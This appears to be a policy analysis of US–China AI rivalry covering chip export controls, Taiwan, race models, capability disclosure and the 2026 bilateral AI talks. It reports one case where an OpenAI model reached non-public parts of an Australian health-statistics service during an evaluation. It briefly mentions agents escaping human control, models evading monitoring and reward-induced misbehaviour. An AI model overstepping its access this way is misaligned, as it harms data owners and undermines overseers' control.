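On 16 October 2026 China proposed controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. The draft would ban the export of models trained on the country's most sensitive data and of agents built for defence or critical infrastructure. It would restrict many other technologies, including designs for AI chips that stack or closely join several components. According to Rong Zhihui (2026) in the Chinese magazine South Reviews, a model would need a licence if training it took at least 10^26 operations, if it has at least two trillion parameters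 (the adjustable numbers inside it), or if it ranks among the world's ten best.

These limits have wide exemptions. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) explains that foreigners could still use Chinese models through apps and websites, and that the rules would not cover technology already published. Rong concludes that the open versions of Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max would be exempt, but Baidu's closed ERNIE 5.0 would not. The draft therefore puts far less pressure on the United States than the rare-earth controls do.

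It has causes other than the chip controls. Rong traces it partly to Manus, a Chinese AI start-up that moved to Singapore and agreed in December 2025 to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion. Beijing blocked the sale in April 2026. The state-media article *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (Global Times, 2026) quotes the commerce ministry as calling the revision routine and aimed at no particular country, but also quotes a Chinese professor who links the list to foreign efforts to restrict China's research while taking its best technology.

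The two governments' measures now partly mirror each other. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have controlled exports of closed models above the same 10^26-operation threshold. Washington never enforced it and formally removed that control in November 2026, a month after China proposed its own. Trivium China, a consultancy, had noted in July that Beijing was moving to limit the spread of Chinese models abroad just as Washington moved to keep them out. Beijing Review's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) shows the commerce ministry objecting to American measures within a week of publishing its own draft.

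Wendy Cutler, a former American trade negotiator, warned that Washington might retaliate for China's draft export controls on AI technology, according to China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology Amid US Trade Truce* (2026). The American rental rule came out one day after China's public consultation closed. The timing looks like retaliation, though Washington also had its own reason to act, since Chinese companies were getting around earlier American controls.

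### DeepSeek's traffic on Huawei chips

On 1 December 2026 DeepSeek published the software it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's Ascend chips, and said that Ascend 950 hardware already carried substantial live traffic. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that requests in a two-hour sample were very long, averaging about 98,000 tokens (word fragments), and that half of them began to receive an answer within 0.28 seconds.

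This is good evidence that Chinese chips can replace American ones for some commercial work. DeepSeek did not say what share of its traffic "substantial" meant, so the extent of the replacement is unclear. Much of the speed also comes from caching, which reuses earlier calculations. The published software runs on Nvidia's Blackwell chips too, so DeepSeek has not committed to Chinese chips alone.

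Running a finished model is also easier than training one. *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) reported in June that Chinese chipmakers were succeeding at running models but struggling with training. In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) write that DeepSeek cannot buy the computing power it needs, but they still expect it to rely mainly on Huawei's hardware and software by 2028, or even 2027. The Chinese financial site CFi (2026) reports that an Ascend chip running V4.1 Flash earned about 118 yuan an hour, compared with 318 on an unnamed rival platform. The site calls this a cost advantage, but the figures measure revenue, and the lower one may mean that each Ascend chip does less work.

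China's shortage is mainly in the number of chips. Epoch AI forecasts that Nvidia will still produce about 100 times as much computing power as Huawei in 2028, even after accounting for both companies' progress. DeepSeek's announcement does not change that forecast much, because better software gets more out of each chip but does not increase the number of chips produced.

This pattern weakens the original military argument for the controls, because a military headquarters mostly needs to run finished models, and Huawei's chips already do that well. The controls therefore do more to slow China's development of its next frontier model than to keep the PLA from getting a useful model.

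### Whether the controls slowed the race

The case for the controls is that China would have far more computing power without them. Reuters, in the AsiaOne report on Beijing's draft, credits them with helping to keep OpenAI and Anthropic ahead. Alibaba's warning that new controls could reduce its investment also suggests that they hold Chinese companies back. In principle, a slower rival gives American companies less reason to hurry.

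The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* (mid-2025) argues the opposite. It says that the controls rest on a speculative fear of what China might do with AGI, that they have pushed Huawei to rebuild the whole chip supply chain at home, and that they have cost American suppliers sales that would have paid for research. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November, made a similar commercial case. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) quotes him as calling surrendering the Chinese market "a disservice to our country". Huang had an obvious interest in selling chips, but that does not make his argument wrong. The Cairo Review's claim that China's leading AI companies have little or no connection with the military is less convincing, because the PLA can use their models without one, as it very likely does with DeepSeek's.

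Both arguments can be true at once, as Richardson's equations help show. Controls make each unit of computing power more expensive for China, which raises b, the drag on its build-up. They may also raise h, China's own motives for building. In the earlier stable example, each country settled at 20. If b rises from 1 to 1.5 and nothing else changes, China settles at 12 and the United States at 16. But if the controls also raise h from 10 to 25, China settles at 24 and the United States at 22, both higher than before, although the race is still stable. In this example, the controls stop reducing China's build-up once h doubles.

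The model treats China's computing power as a single quantity, but export controls may reduce it now and increase it later by prompting China to build its own chip factories. These factories take years to build and keep producing chips after the controls end. This delayed effect is the strongest reason to doubt that controls that succeed in the short term will slow the race.

The state funds were already growing before 2022, so their size cannot show whether industrial policy or the export controls explain more of Chinese suppliers' gains in market share. Comparing types of chips would be a better test. If Chinese suppliers have gained share just as quickly in ordinary chips that Washington never restricted, industrial policy probably explains most of the change. If they have gained much faster in AI chips and high-bandwidth memory, the controls probably matter more. The comparison would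 have to account for demand, since AI chips have become far more valuable everywhere.

The January 2026 relaxation of US export controls also tested whether Chinese companies wanted domestic chips only because they could not get better ones. If so, they should have switched back. Large companies did take what they could get, about 10,000 H200s each, and Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of the licensed chips in the quarter to 25 October, but the Chinese government held back the rest. This suggests that China's push for self-sufficiency no longer depends on each American decision. It does not show whether the controls created that determination or Beijing already had it.

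The evidence about the export controls that will be hardest to dismiss is which chips Chinese laboratories use to train their models. If one of them trains a model near the frontier entirely on domestic chips by 2028, the controls will have gained the United States a few years but created a permanent competitor. If Chinese laboratories are still waiting to buy Nvidia chips, the case for the controls will look much stronger.

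### Taiwan's factories and the incentive for war

Nvidia designs its chips but does not make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the H200 and most of the world's other leading AI chips. A 2021 industry study estimated that Taiwan had 92 per cent of the world's capacity to make the most advanced processors. TSMC has since opened a factory in Arizona, but the American AI industry still depends on Taiwan, which China claims and which lies about 130 kilometres from the Chinese coast at the nearest point.

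Some people call this concentration a "silicon shield". A war would probably close the factories, which would hurt China's own manufacturers and give Washington a strong reason to defend Taiwan. China could not easily capture the factories in working order. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2022 that an invasion would leave them inoperable because they depend on constant contact with foreign suppliers.

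Others think the factories could make an attack on Taiwan more likely. The Cairo Review warns that if Beijing believed American companies were close to AGI with chips made in Taiwan, it might take action against the island that it would not otherwise have considered. To cut off the chips, China would only need to close the factories, not capture them.

Export controls strengthen the second argument because they reduce what China would lose in a war over Taiwan. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose Beijing values peace at 0 and such a war at −40, leaving chips aside.

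| Situation | Value of war to Beijing |
|---|---|
| China relies on Taiwan's AI chips and would lose them | −55 |
| China cannot buy those chips anyway | −40 |
| China cannot buy them, and war would also halt the American build-up | −15 |

War is worse than peace for China in every row, so the factories alone give Beijing no reason to attack. But if Beijing expected peace under a lasting American lead to have a payoff of −20, it would prefer war in the last row, though not in the other two.

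The last row probably exaggerates the benefit. Chips already in use would keep working if TSMC's factories closed, so American companies would keep their existing advantage for some time. China would also lose the many Taiwanese chips that Washington does not restrict, such as those in phones and cars. Beijing's claim to Taiwan is much older than the AI industry, so chips are unlikely to be the main reason for a war, though they might influence its timing.

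Chinese self-sufficiency in chips could make a war over Taiwan more or less likely. China would lose less in a war, which weakens deterrence, but it would also have less fear of falling behind, which weakens its motive to attack. New American factories would reduce what China could gain by closing Taiwan's, but they would also weaken Washington's economic reason to defend the island. The most dangerous period would be one in which China no longer needed Taiwan's chips and the United States still did. Export controls bring that period closer for AI chips, because they force China to manage without Taiwan's whether or not its own industry is ready.

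None of this creates much pressure to strike within hours. Neither side's chip factories would help it win a battle that week, and neither side can save its factories by attacking first. The incentive to strike is preventive, and it grows or shrinks over years.

### Denial as a slow preventive attack

A government that refuses to sell chips to a rival can have the same motive as one that bombs a rival's data centres, which is to stop the rival from growing stronger. The January 2026 rule was openly meant to keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States, and its cap on sales would have limited China to half as many of each chip as the United States. CNAS's list of recommendations includes both keeping American technology out of Chinese AI and rehearsing an intervention to stop Chinese AGI. Officials in Beijing could easily see export controls and such an intervention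 as parts of one plan. In March 2023 Xi Jinping had already accused Western countries, led by the United States, of containing, encircling and suppressing China.

Still, refusing to sell chips is not an attack in the ordinary sense, because it destroys nothing, kills nobody and can be reversed, as the US government has done several times. It also leaves China time to find another way to respond. For crisis stability, export controls are therefore much safer than the sabotage that MAIM relies on, although both aim to delay a rival.

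The American oil embargo of 1941 shows how denial can lead to war. Japan bought most of its oil from the United States and had reserves for perhaps two years. Each month of waiting left its navy with less fuel, so its leaders decided to fight while they still could. Chips, unlike oil, are not used up. China keeps the ones it has, makes more each year and faces no date after which its forces stop working. Unlike Japan in 1941, it would also be attacking a nuclear power.

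Chip controls would look more like the 1941 US oil embargo on Japan if they came suddenly and seemed permanent. If Washington cut off all chips, spare parts and factory maintenance during a confrontation over Taiwan, Chinese leaders might see it as the first move in a war and conclude that their position would only get worse. Washington could reduce that risk by setting the controls in peacetime, saying what would lead it to relax them, and not changing them during a crisis.

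## Whether visible AI capabilities calm the competition

Governments set chip controls, budgets and war plans according to what they think a rival's AI can do, and they often guess wrong. In November and December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published measurements that AI companies normally keep secret, partly so that developers could agree on when to slow down. Publishing such measurements can reassure a rival that feared something worse, but it can also confirm the rival's fears or show the rival that it is close enough to win by taking risks.

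### What there is to see

| What the rival sees | How it could calm | How it could alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Model capabilities | Ends fear of an imagined breakthrough | Confirms a real one |
| Computing power | Gives early warning of a large project, with time to talk | Looks like a build-up, and shows an attacker where to aim |
| Military uses | Shows that people still approve each attack | Shows how quickly an attack could come |
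| Safety practices | Makes an accident seem less likely | Suggests a cautious developer that a rival could overtake |

Computing power is the easiest AI capability to check from outside, because satellites can photograph a large data centre and its cooling equipment. Military use is probably the hardest, and learning more about it can either reassure or alarm a rival. Beijing would worry less about a machine starting a war if it knew that Maven's operators had to confirm every target, but it would worry more about the safety of its missile launchers if it also learned that the operators took only seconds to do so.

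Companies already reveal a good deal about capabilities and safety. Many publish a system card with each new model, which describes the model's test results and safeguards. Open weights reveal more because a foreign government can test the model itself, as American and British testers did with Kimi K3, instead of trusting the developer's results. But the strongest American models are closed, so Chinese officials depend more on what the companies choose to report. Neither system cards nor open weights reveal much about unreleased models.

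### Kreps and Brundage on speed

The collection by Kreps and colleagues includes opposite views of a fast race from the political scientist Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI. Kreps thinks the long approach to AGI is the most dangerous time, when governments know that something important is coming but can't tell how close their rivals are. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when deep uncertainty between Washington and Moscow contributed to crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She prefers a fast race, provided that rivals can follow each other's progress through published tests, figures on computing power and descriptions of new models, without needing inspections or each other's code.

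Kreps also expects AGI itself to help, because a government could use it to simulate how a rival would interpret a blockade or sanctions. If both governments ran their own systems under shared rules for testing and reporting, they might at least start from similar forecasts. She admits that openness creates a prisoner's dilemma, since a country that discloses its capabilities while its rival hides them may end up worse off. She also acknowledges that China might prefer secrecy.

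Brundage thinks speed is itself the danger. Companies already cut corners on safety because they benefit from being first, and the consequences will grow as governments adopt AI for national security. In 2025 he expected AI to be able to do most economically valuable computer work by 2027. He wants rigorous safety and security standards around the world, with compliance that outsiders can verify.

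Kreps links speed with visibility, but the calming effect in her argument comes from visibility. A slow, visible race would provide the same information with more time to act on it. Speed helps only by shortening the period of uncertainty. Kreps assumed that AGI was 15 to 30 years away, which left a long period to shorten, but if AGI is much closer, hurrying gains less. Fast progress also makes any disclosure go out of date sooner. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, an American group that tests AI models, found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

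Brundage's argument about speed is stronger, but some of the hurry he describes comes from not knowing what the other side has. In the late 1950s, for example, Americans feared a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. Satellite photographs soon showed that the Soviets had only a few long-range missiles, which eased the fear in Washington. In October 1961 the deputy defence secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, said publicly how far ahead the United States was. Some historians think this exposure of Soviet weakness helped persuade the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to send missiles to Cuba the following year.

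### When knowing more makes a race riskier

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a level of skill and chooses how much care to take. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus care wins. The less care the winner took, the more likely its AI is to cause a disaster. In the model, the danger grows as teams learn more about each other's skill, and even about their own.

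These are the model's average chances of disaster for two teams. The level of care ranges from 0 to 1 in both races. Bitter rivals consider the other team's victory as bad as a disaster, while milder rivals value it half as much as their own victory.

| What each team knows | Skill from 0 to 2, bitter rivals | Skill from 0 to 1, milder rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Neither team's skill | 0% | 0% |
| Its own skill only | 33% | 56% |
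| Both teams' skill | 42% | 42% |

Teams that know nothing about capabilities take full care, because taking slightly less would rarely change who wins. If bitter rivals know all capabilities, the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows. With a lead of 0.3, its level of care is 0.3, because if it took any more, the other team could win by taking less.

The United States and China already have a fair idea of their own abilities, so the most important step is from the second row to the third, where each also sees its rival's. This openness raises the danger in the first race and lowers it in the second, so the general conclusion is too strong. In both races, a leader that can see its rival takes fewer risks if it is far ahead but cuts corners if its lead is narrow. Which effect is larger depends on how much skill matters and how much the rivals fear each other's victory.

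*Safety Not Guaranteed: International Races for Risky Technologies* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary paper, models a race between two states that learn about the technology as they go. In each period, a state can deploy a safer or a more capable version, or wait until it understands the technology better. A state that is far behind tends to give up. One that is a little closer, and very hostile to the leader, gambles on a risky version because it can't win any other way, and the leader may then take more risks too. This result concerns the states' positions rather than disclosure, but a state can learn its position from disclosure. If China believed it was hopelessly behind, it might become more dangerous on learning that it was only a few months behind.

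In the same model, sharing safety research can raise the total risk, because even a small improvement in safety can tempt states to deploy versions of a technology they would otherwise have held back. This happens less between bitter enemies, who were already willing to take the risk, which is mildly encouraging for exchanges between Washington and Beijing.

### When disclosure prevents an attack

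Openness can also change the decision to attack. In the earlier example of a declining state, attacking was the better choice once the chance of a decisive American advantage exceeded 37.5 per cent. Suppose Beijing thinks the chance is 50 per cent and, with no further information, attacks. If Washington could prove whether the advantage was real, Beijing would attack only if it was, which halves the chance of war.

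Suppose Beijing thinks the chance is 30 per cent. Without proof it would hold back, but disclosure would give it a reason to attack in the 30 per cent of cases where its suspicion is correct. Disclosure therefore helps when suspicion is already high enough to be dangerous, but does harm when uncertainty was preventing an attack.

Washington might try to disclose only good news. Beijing would then start to assume that silence means bad news, although an American company can always say it is protecting trade secrets.

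The example also assumes that Beijing believes the evidence and can respond to a real advantage only by attacking or submitting. Disclosure is safer if it comes early, while a rival still has time to protect its forces or negotiate. It is also safer if it doesn't help the rival build the same system. A test score gives the rival less help than a description of how the developer achieved it.

### The dead zone and the AI cartel

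Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in an arms-control "dead zone" and contrast it with nuclear technology, which depends on distinctive plants that serve a narrow purpose. Inspectors can visit an enrichment plant without learning much about the rest of the economy, but military AI is not separate from the rest of the economy in that way.

If the United States and China agreed not to train models for finding mobile missile launchers, an inspector who saw only the data centre would learn almost nothing about compliance. The inspector might catch a violation by examining the models, training data and records of use, but would also learn the company's best methods and the military's weaknesses, which neither country would accept.

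Even a friendly inspector may be unable to publish much of its evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and say what kind of evidence was missing, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". A Chinese inspector would surely see less than METR did, and Beijing has little reason to trust an American group's account of what was withheld.

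Vaynman and Volpe propose making military AI easier to recognise instead of trying to limit AI as a whole. A cartel of leading states and companies would agree on standards for military systems, such as verifiable watermarks, separate hardware or particular safety procedures. Companies might join because governments would pay more for approved systems, outsiders could lose access to valuable markets, or states would help pay for compliance.

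This would require much less than a treaty on all AI, and it gives companies a reason to cooperate. But a system without a military watermark could still be military. Armed forces also like commercial models because they can use the same software as everyone else. Separate military data centres would give an enemy less excuse for hitting a bank's servers, as Iran may have done in the Gulf, but the enemy would also know exactly which buildings to bomb.

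### Chips that could prove how someone used them

Engineers have proposed a way around the dead zone that would let a chip's owner prove one fact about how the chip is used and keep everything else secret. In 2025, James Petrie, Onni Aarne, Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple described a detailed version called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees.

A small extra processor would sit beside the AI chip and monitor the data going in and out. It could count the calculations in a training run and compare them with an agreed limit. It would then sign a short statement with a secret digital key. An inspector could check the signature and learn that the run had stayed within the limit, without seeing the model or the data. A sealed case around both processors would disable the chip if it detected an attempt to open it. The two governments could later agree on new rules and install them as software.

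A simpler device would only confirm a chip's location, by timing its reply to a trusted server. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of the server's request, the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away.

Some parts of the system already exist, such as the Nvidia H100's ability to prove cryptographically what software it is running. No one has built the full system, and the hardest part may be a case that could withstand months of tampering in a hostile state's laboratory. Engineers would also have to combine reports from tens of thousands of chips into one reliable statement about a training run. Millions of existing chips lack the extra processor, so a government could use them for anything it wanted to hide.

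Both countries would also have to trust whoever designed and made the device. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its H20 chip, after American lawmakers proposed location tracking for exported chips. An open design that Chinese engineers could examine would help, but they would still need to know that the factory had followed it.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic revealed

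In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training (lower is better). He wanted laboratories to adopt common limits based partly on this number, and to cross each one only when they had become better at understanding and monitoring their models. He acknowledged that competitors would learn from the figures where OpenAI stood, but thought shared safety measures were more urgent.

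Cotra and Denain (2026) report in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. But Machine Heart (2026), a Chinese technology outlet, notes that METR found no comparable acceleration in a broader index of the models' abilities. A foreign official who saw only the loss figures might think that AI had begun to improve itself out of control.

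Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied on 4 December with Anthropic's loss figures and three objections to using loss as a limit. The first is that loss misses what a model gains from later reinforcement learning. According to Machine Heart, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the ability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137. A limit on loss could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

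Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also points out that a company could make its loss look worse at almost no cost, since customers don't pay for low loss. This matters even more between governments, because a state could do this to hide a lead. His third objection is that a limit would push laboratories to rely more on reward training, where one badly designed reward can teach a model to misbehave. He would keep loss as an early warning and add tests of finished models, including their ability to evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research. Outside evaluators based at the companies would also test unreleased models.

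These disclosures may have affected perceptions of the American lead more than the prospects for restraint. Anthropic revealed three unreleased models, the newest of which scored 186.3 on the index, against 179.4 for its best public model. Foreign testers who compare only public models may therefore underestimate what American companies have, though Chinese companies may have unreleased models as well. Machine Heart ran a headline saying that Anthropic had exposed three generations of "super-strong" internal models. One headline is poor evidence of what Chinese leaders think, but it shows how easily the press can report a contribution to a debate about slowing down as news of a growing lead.

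The number of operations used to train a model is what special chips could verify most easily, but it is becoming a less informative measure of the race. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, which is the threshold in China's draft export controls. Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding that threshold in a single run, because better methods now contribute so much. A country's total computing power still matters, since companies need it for experiments and for later training.

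Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes reporting how much AI research AI systems do, how well people oversee the company's AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. The first measure would be the most useful to Beijing because it bears directly on where supporters of MAIM would draw a red line. It would also be among the hardest to verify from outside.

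### Six weeks of delay, or three days

Anthropic has also tried to lead by example. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for slower progress so that safety work could keep up. The plan included coordination with China, but Anthropic took some first steps alone at the end of November. Gangwar's *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (2026) reports that the company moved the start of its next pretraining run from November to January to improve security and alignment. It will also wait 14 days before using a new model to help build better ones.

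The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that figure is slightly too low. The group's model estimates a larger effect from the 14-day wait. If Anthropic kept to it throughout a period of rapid progress, full automation of AI research would arrive about two weeks later. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei (2026) suggests for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, would postpone it by about two months. These forecasts are very uncertain, but the comparison makes sense because a laboratory can do a lot of research while it waits to start one training run, and much less if it can't use its best model.

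Beijing has little reason to respond to one company's three-day delay, especially since it can't confirm the delay. Chips that aren't training the next Claude model can do other work, and a satellite photograph would look the same either way. Amodei also writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first" and wants to keep the export controls, so Chinese officials could see pacing as something Americans favour only while the US is ahead.

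Eli Lifland's group wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then negotiate a joint slowdown. The pause would be a more convincing signal because it would use up part of a short lead. The two race models lead to different conclusions about whether shrinking the lead would be safe. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a leader with a smaller lead takes less care, but Stafford and his co-authors find that a capable and very hostile laggard has less reason to gamble once it catches up. Amodei's evaluators could confirm that an American pause was real, but China would need to help choose them before it could rely on them.

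## US–China talks and confidence-building measures

Confidence-building measures, such as notifications, hotlines and rules for keeping drones apart, make it less likely that one side misreads the other. Two governments can agree to them without opening their laboratories to each other or limiting what either may build. Trump and Xi discussed AI at three summits in 2026, and their governments promised a channel for AI incidents. By late November, neither government had said publicly who would staff it or when to use it.

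### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans wanted to discuss the risks of advanced AI, including Chinese misuse of it. A foreign ministry official responsible for North America led the Chinese delegation, which complained about American restrictions on China's AI industry. The two sides issued no joint statement and set no date for another meeting. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, finds it remarkable that the two leading AI powers then went more than two years without official AI talks.

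In Lima on 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar promise in 2022, and American officials had been asking China to match it. The statement is not legally binding, provides no way to check compliance, and does not cover early-warning software or the advice that reaches a leader. Both governments probably gave up little by agreeing to it, since neither seems to have wanted a machine to decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

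In Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) confirmed a few days later. According to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, AI was only lightly discussed at the summit, and neither government's account explicitly mentioned the technology rivalry. The leaders also endorsed "strategic stability", but Liu's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* points out that they define the term differently.

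Before the next summit, Asia Times reported that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington wanted AI talks because it feared losing its lead. If officials in Beijing believe this too, they have a reason to hold out for concessions on chips.

The US and Chinese trade teams then discussed AI as part of their negotiations in September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spent much of his effort on an emergency line. According to Sing Tao Daily, AI agents that escape human control were among the main risks he wanted it to cover. Xi's state visit to Washington followed on 23–25 September.

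### Comparing the September texts

The White House published its account of the Washington summit as *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published its own as *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), on the site ChinaTechNews, quotes the passages on AI from both.

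| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

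Trump prefers to call AI in general "super intelligence", so both governments probably mean the same thing. But according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), the White House said that the two sides had agreed to use the new term, while the Chinese text doesn't use it. This difference could affect incident reporting. Superintelligence in its usual sense does not exist yet, so an official who did not want to report a crashed drone could say that it was not a superintelligence incident. Trump and Xi discussed superintelligence again in November without defining it, according to *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (BigGo Finance, 2026).

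The Chinese text adds that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". The memorandum may do more for crisis stability than the AI channel, because it would connect the people who command ships and aircraft. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes the Chinese statement as light on details. It also quotes Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, who saw the military and working-level contacts as an attempt to make stability last beyond the two leaders' personal diplomacy.

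### What happened in November

The two sides came to the November exchange with different agendas, though both covered incidents. People close to the Chinese negotiators told Yuyuan Tantian, a social-media account linked to China's state broadcaster, that the Chinese side wanted to agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. It also wanted rules on which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what should follow if a government fails to report one. Its third aim was to give more countries a voice. Bessent's list, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, included checks on advanced systems before release and human authority over important decisions.

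It is unclear whether the exchange took place. The Russian agency Sputnik reported that Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the United States had begun work on a new round of AI talks. A week later, EconoTimes reported that neither government had announced a date. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, but press reports of their meeting mention no separate session of the dialogue. Both governments kept their promise if the leaders' own conversation counts as the exchange, but there is no public evidence that officials held a meeting with an agenda.

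Even less is known about the channel. Bessent said in his 10 November speech that the two governments were still setting it up. Neither has named the office that will run it, published a definition of an incident, or reported using the channel, although they could use it without announcing it.

EconoTimes mentions a case that shows why the definition matters. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian health-statistics service. OpenAI found no sign that the model had reached individual patients' records. An American official could not tell from the September texts whether to report such an event to Beijing. If the model had entered a Chinese ministry's server instead, Chinese security officers would probably have suspected American intelligence. Christopher LaRoche, whose Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article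 EconoTimes cites, warned that without shared criteria a technical event could look like an attack.

The Shenzhen talks produced one new commitment, though its wording is loose. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent describes an agreement that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". The first phrase would cover a ship's automatic defence against missiles, but the second might not. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports that no written statement released after the talks contains the agreement. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) quotes China's account, which includes only the general aim of keeping AI "always under human control". *Trump and Xi agreed to keep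 humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that a week later neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

Both governments published the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. The 2026 agreement is much broader, but it is known mainly from one official's description. It would also change little for systems such as Maven, where people already approve each strike.

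Bessent told CNBC that the agreement had "nothing to do with competition" and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead. The United States had tightened its chip controls three days before the leaders met.

### Five proposals

Many of the best-known suggestions come from *AI and International Stability* (2021), a CNAS report by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre. The table combines some of them with ideas from the 2026 talks.

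| Measure | Misreading it could prevent | Crisis stability | Arms-race stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of tests | A trial of a drone swarm looks like the start of an attack | Helps | Helps a little, by reducing surprises |
| Marking of autonomous vehicles | A software error looks like an officer's order | Helps | No effect |
| Rules for encounters between uncrewed systems | A drone that has lost its link looks hostile | Helps | No effect |
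| Limits near nuclear command | A fault or a spying program looks like a disarming strike | Helps most | Helps, by reducing the need for more warheads |
| Shared definitions of incidents | A runaway model looks like a cyberattack | Helps | Helps a little, if reports correct false beliefs about the rival |

Advance notice of tests has a good precedent in the agreement Washington and Moscow have had since 1988 to announce launches of long-range ballistic missiles at least 24 hours ahead. China has no such agreement with the United States, but it gave Washington some warning before it fired a long-range missile into the Pacific in September 2024. The AI equivalent would be notice of large trials of autonomous boats or aircraft near the other side's forces. Such notice would miss many changes in how drones behave, because a software update can alter a whole fleet without any trial that a rival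 could see.

Marking uncrewed vehicles with a light, a painted symbol or a radio signal would tell a ship's captain that the vehicle ahead has no crew and may be acting on its own. But people attack uncrewed vehicles more readily. In December 2016 a Chinese navy ship seized an American underwater glider off the Philippines while the glider's American mother ship was nearby, and returned it five days later. The loss of an uncrewed vehicle is also easier to forgive. When Iran shot down a large American drone in June 2019, Trump called off a retaliatory strike and said it would have mattered a great deal if a pilot had been aboard. Marking might therefore lead to more incidents, but less dangerous ones.

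Rules for encounters would build on the 1972 US–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea, which banned mock attacks on each other's ships and had the two navies review their complaints every year. China and the United States adopted their own rules for ships and aircraft in 2014 and 2015. These rules fit drone boats badly, partly because the law of the sea defines a warship as having a military crew. New rules could set a minimum distance, give each side a radio frequency for reaching a drone's operators, and require any drone that loses its link to broadcast a distress signal and turn away from the nearest ship. In the imagined collision in the Taiwan Strait, a distress signal would have given the destroyer's captain evidence of a malfunction within seconds, although the captain would still have had to consider that an attacker might fake the signal.

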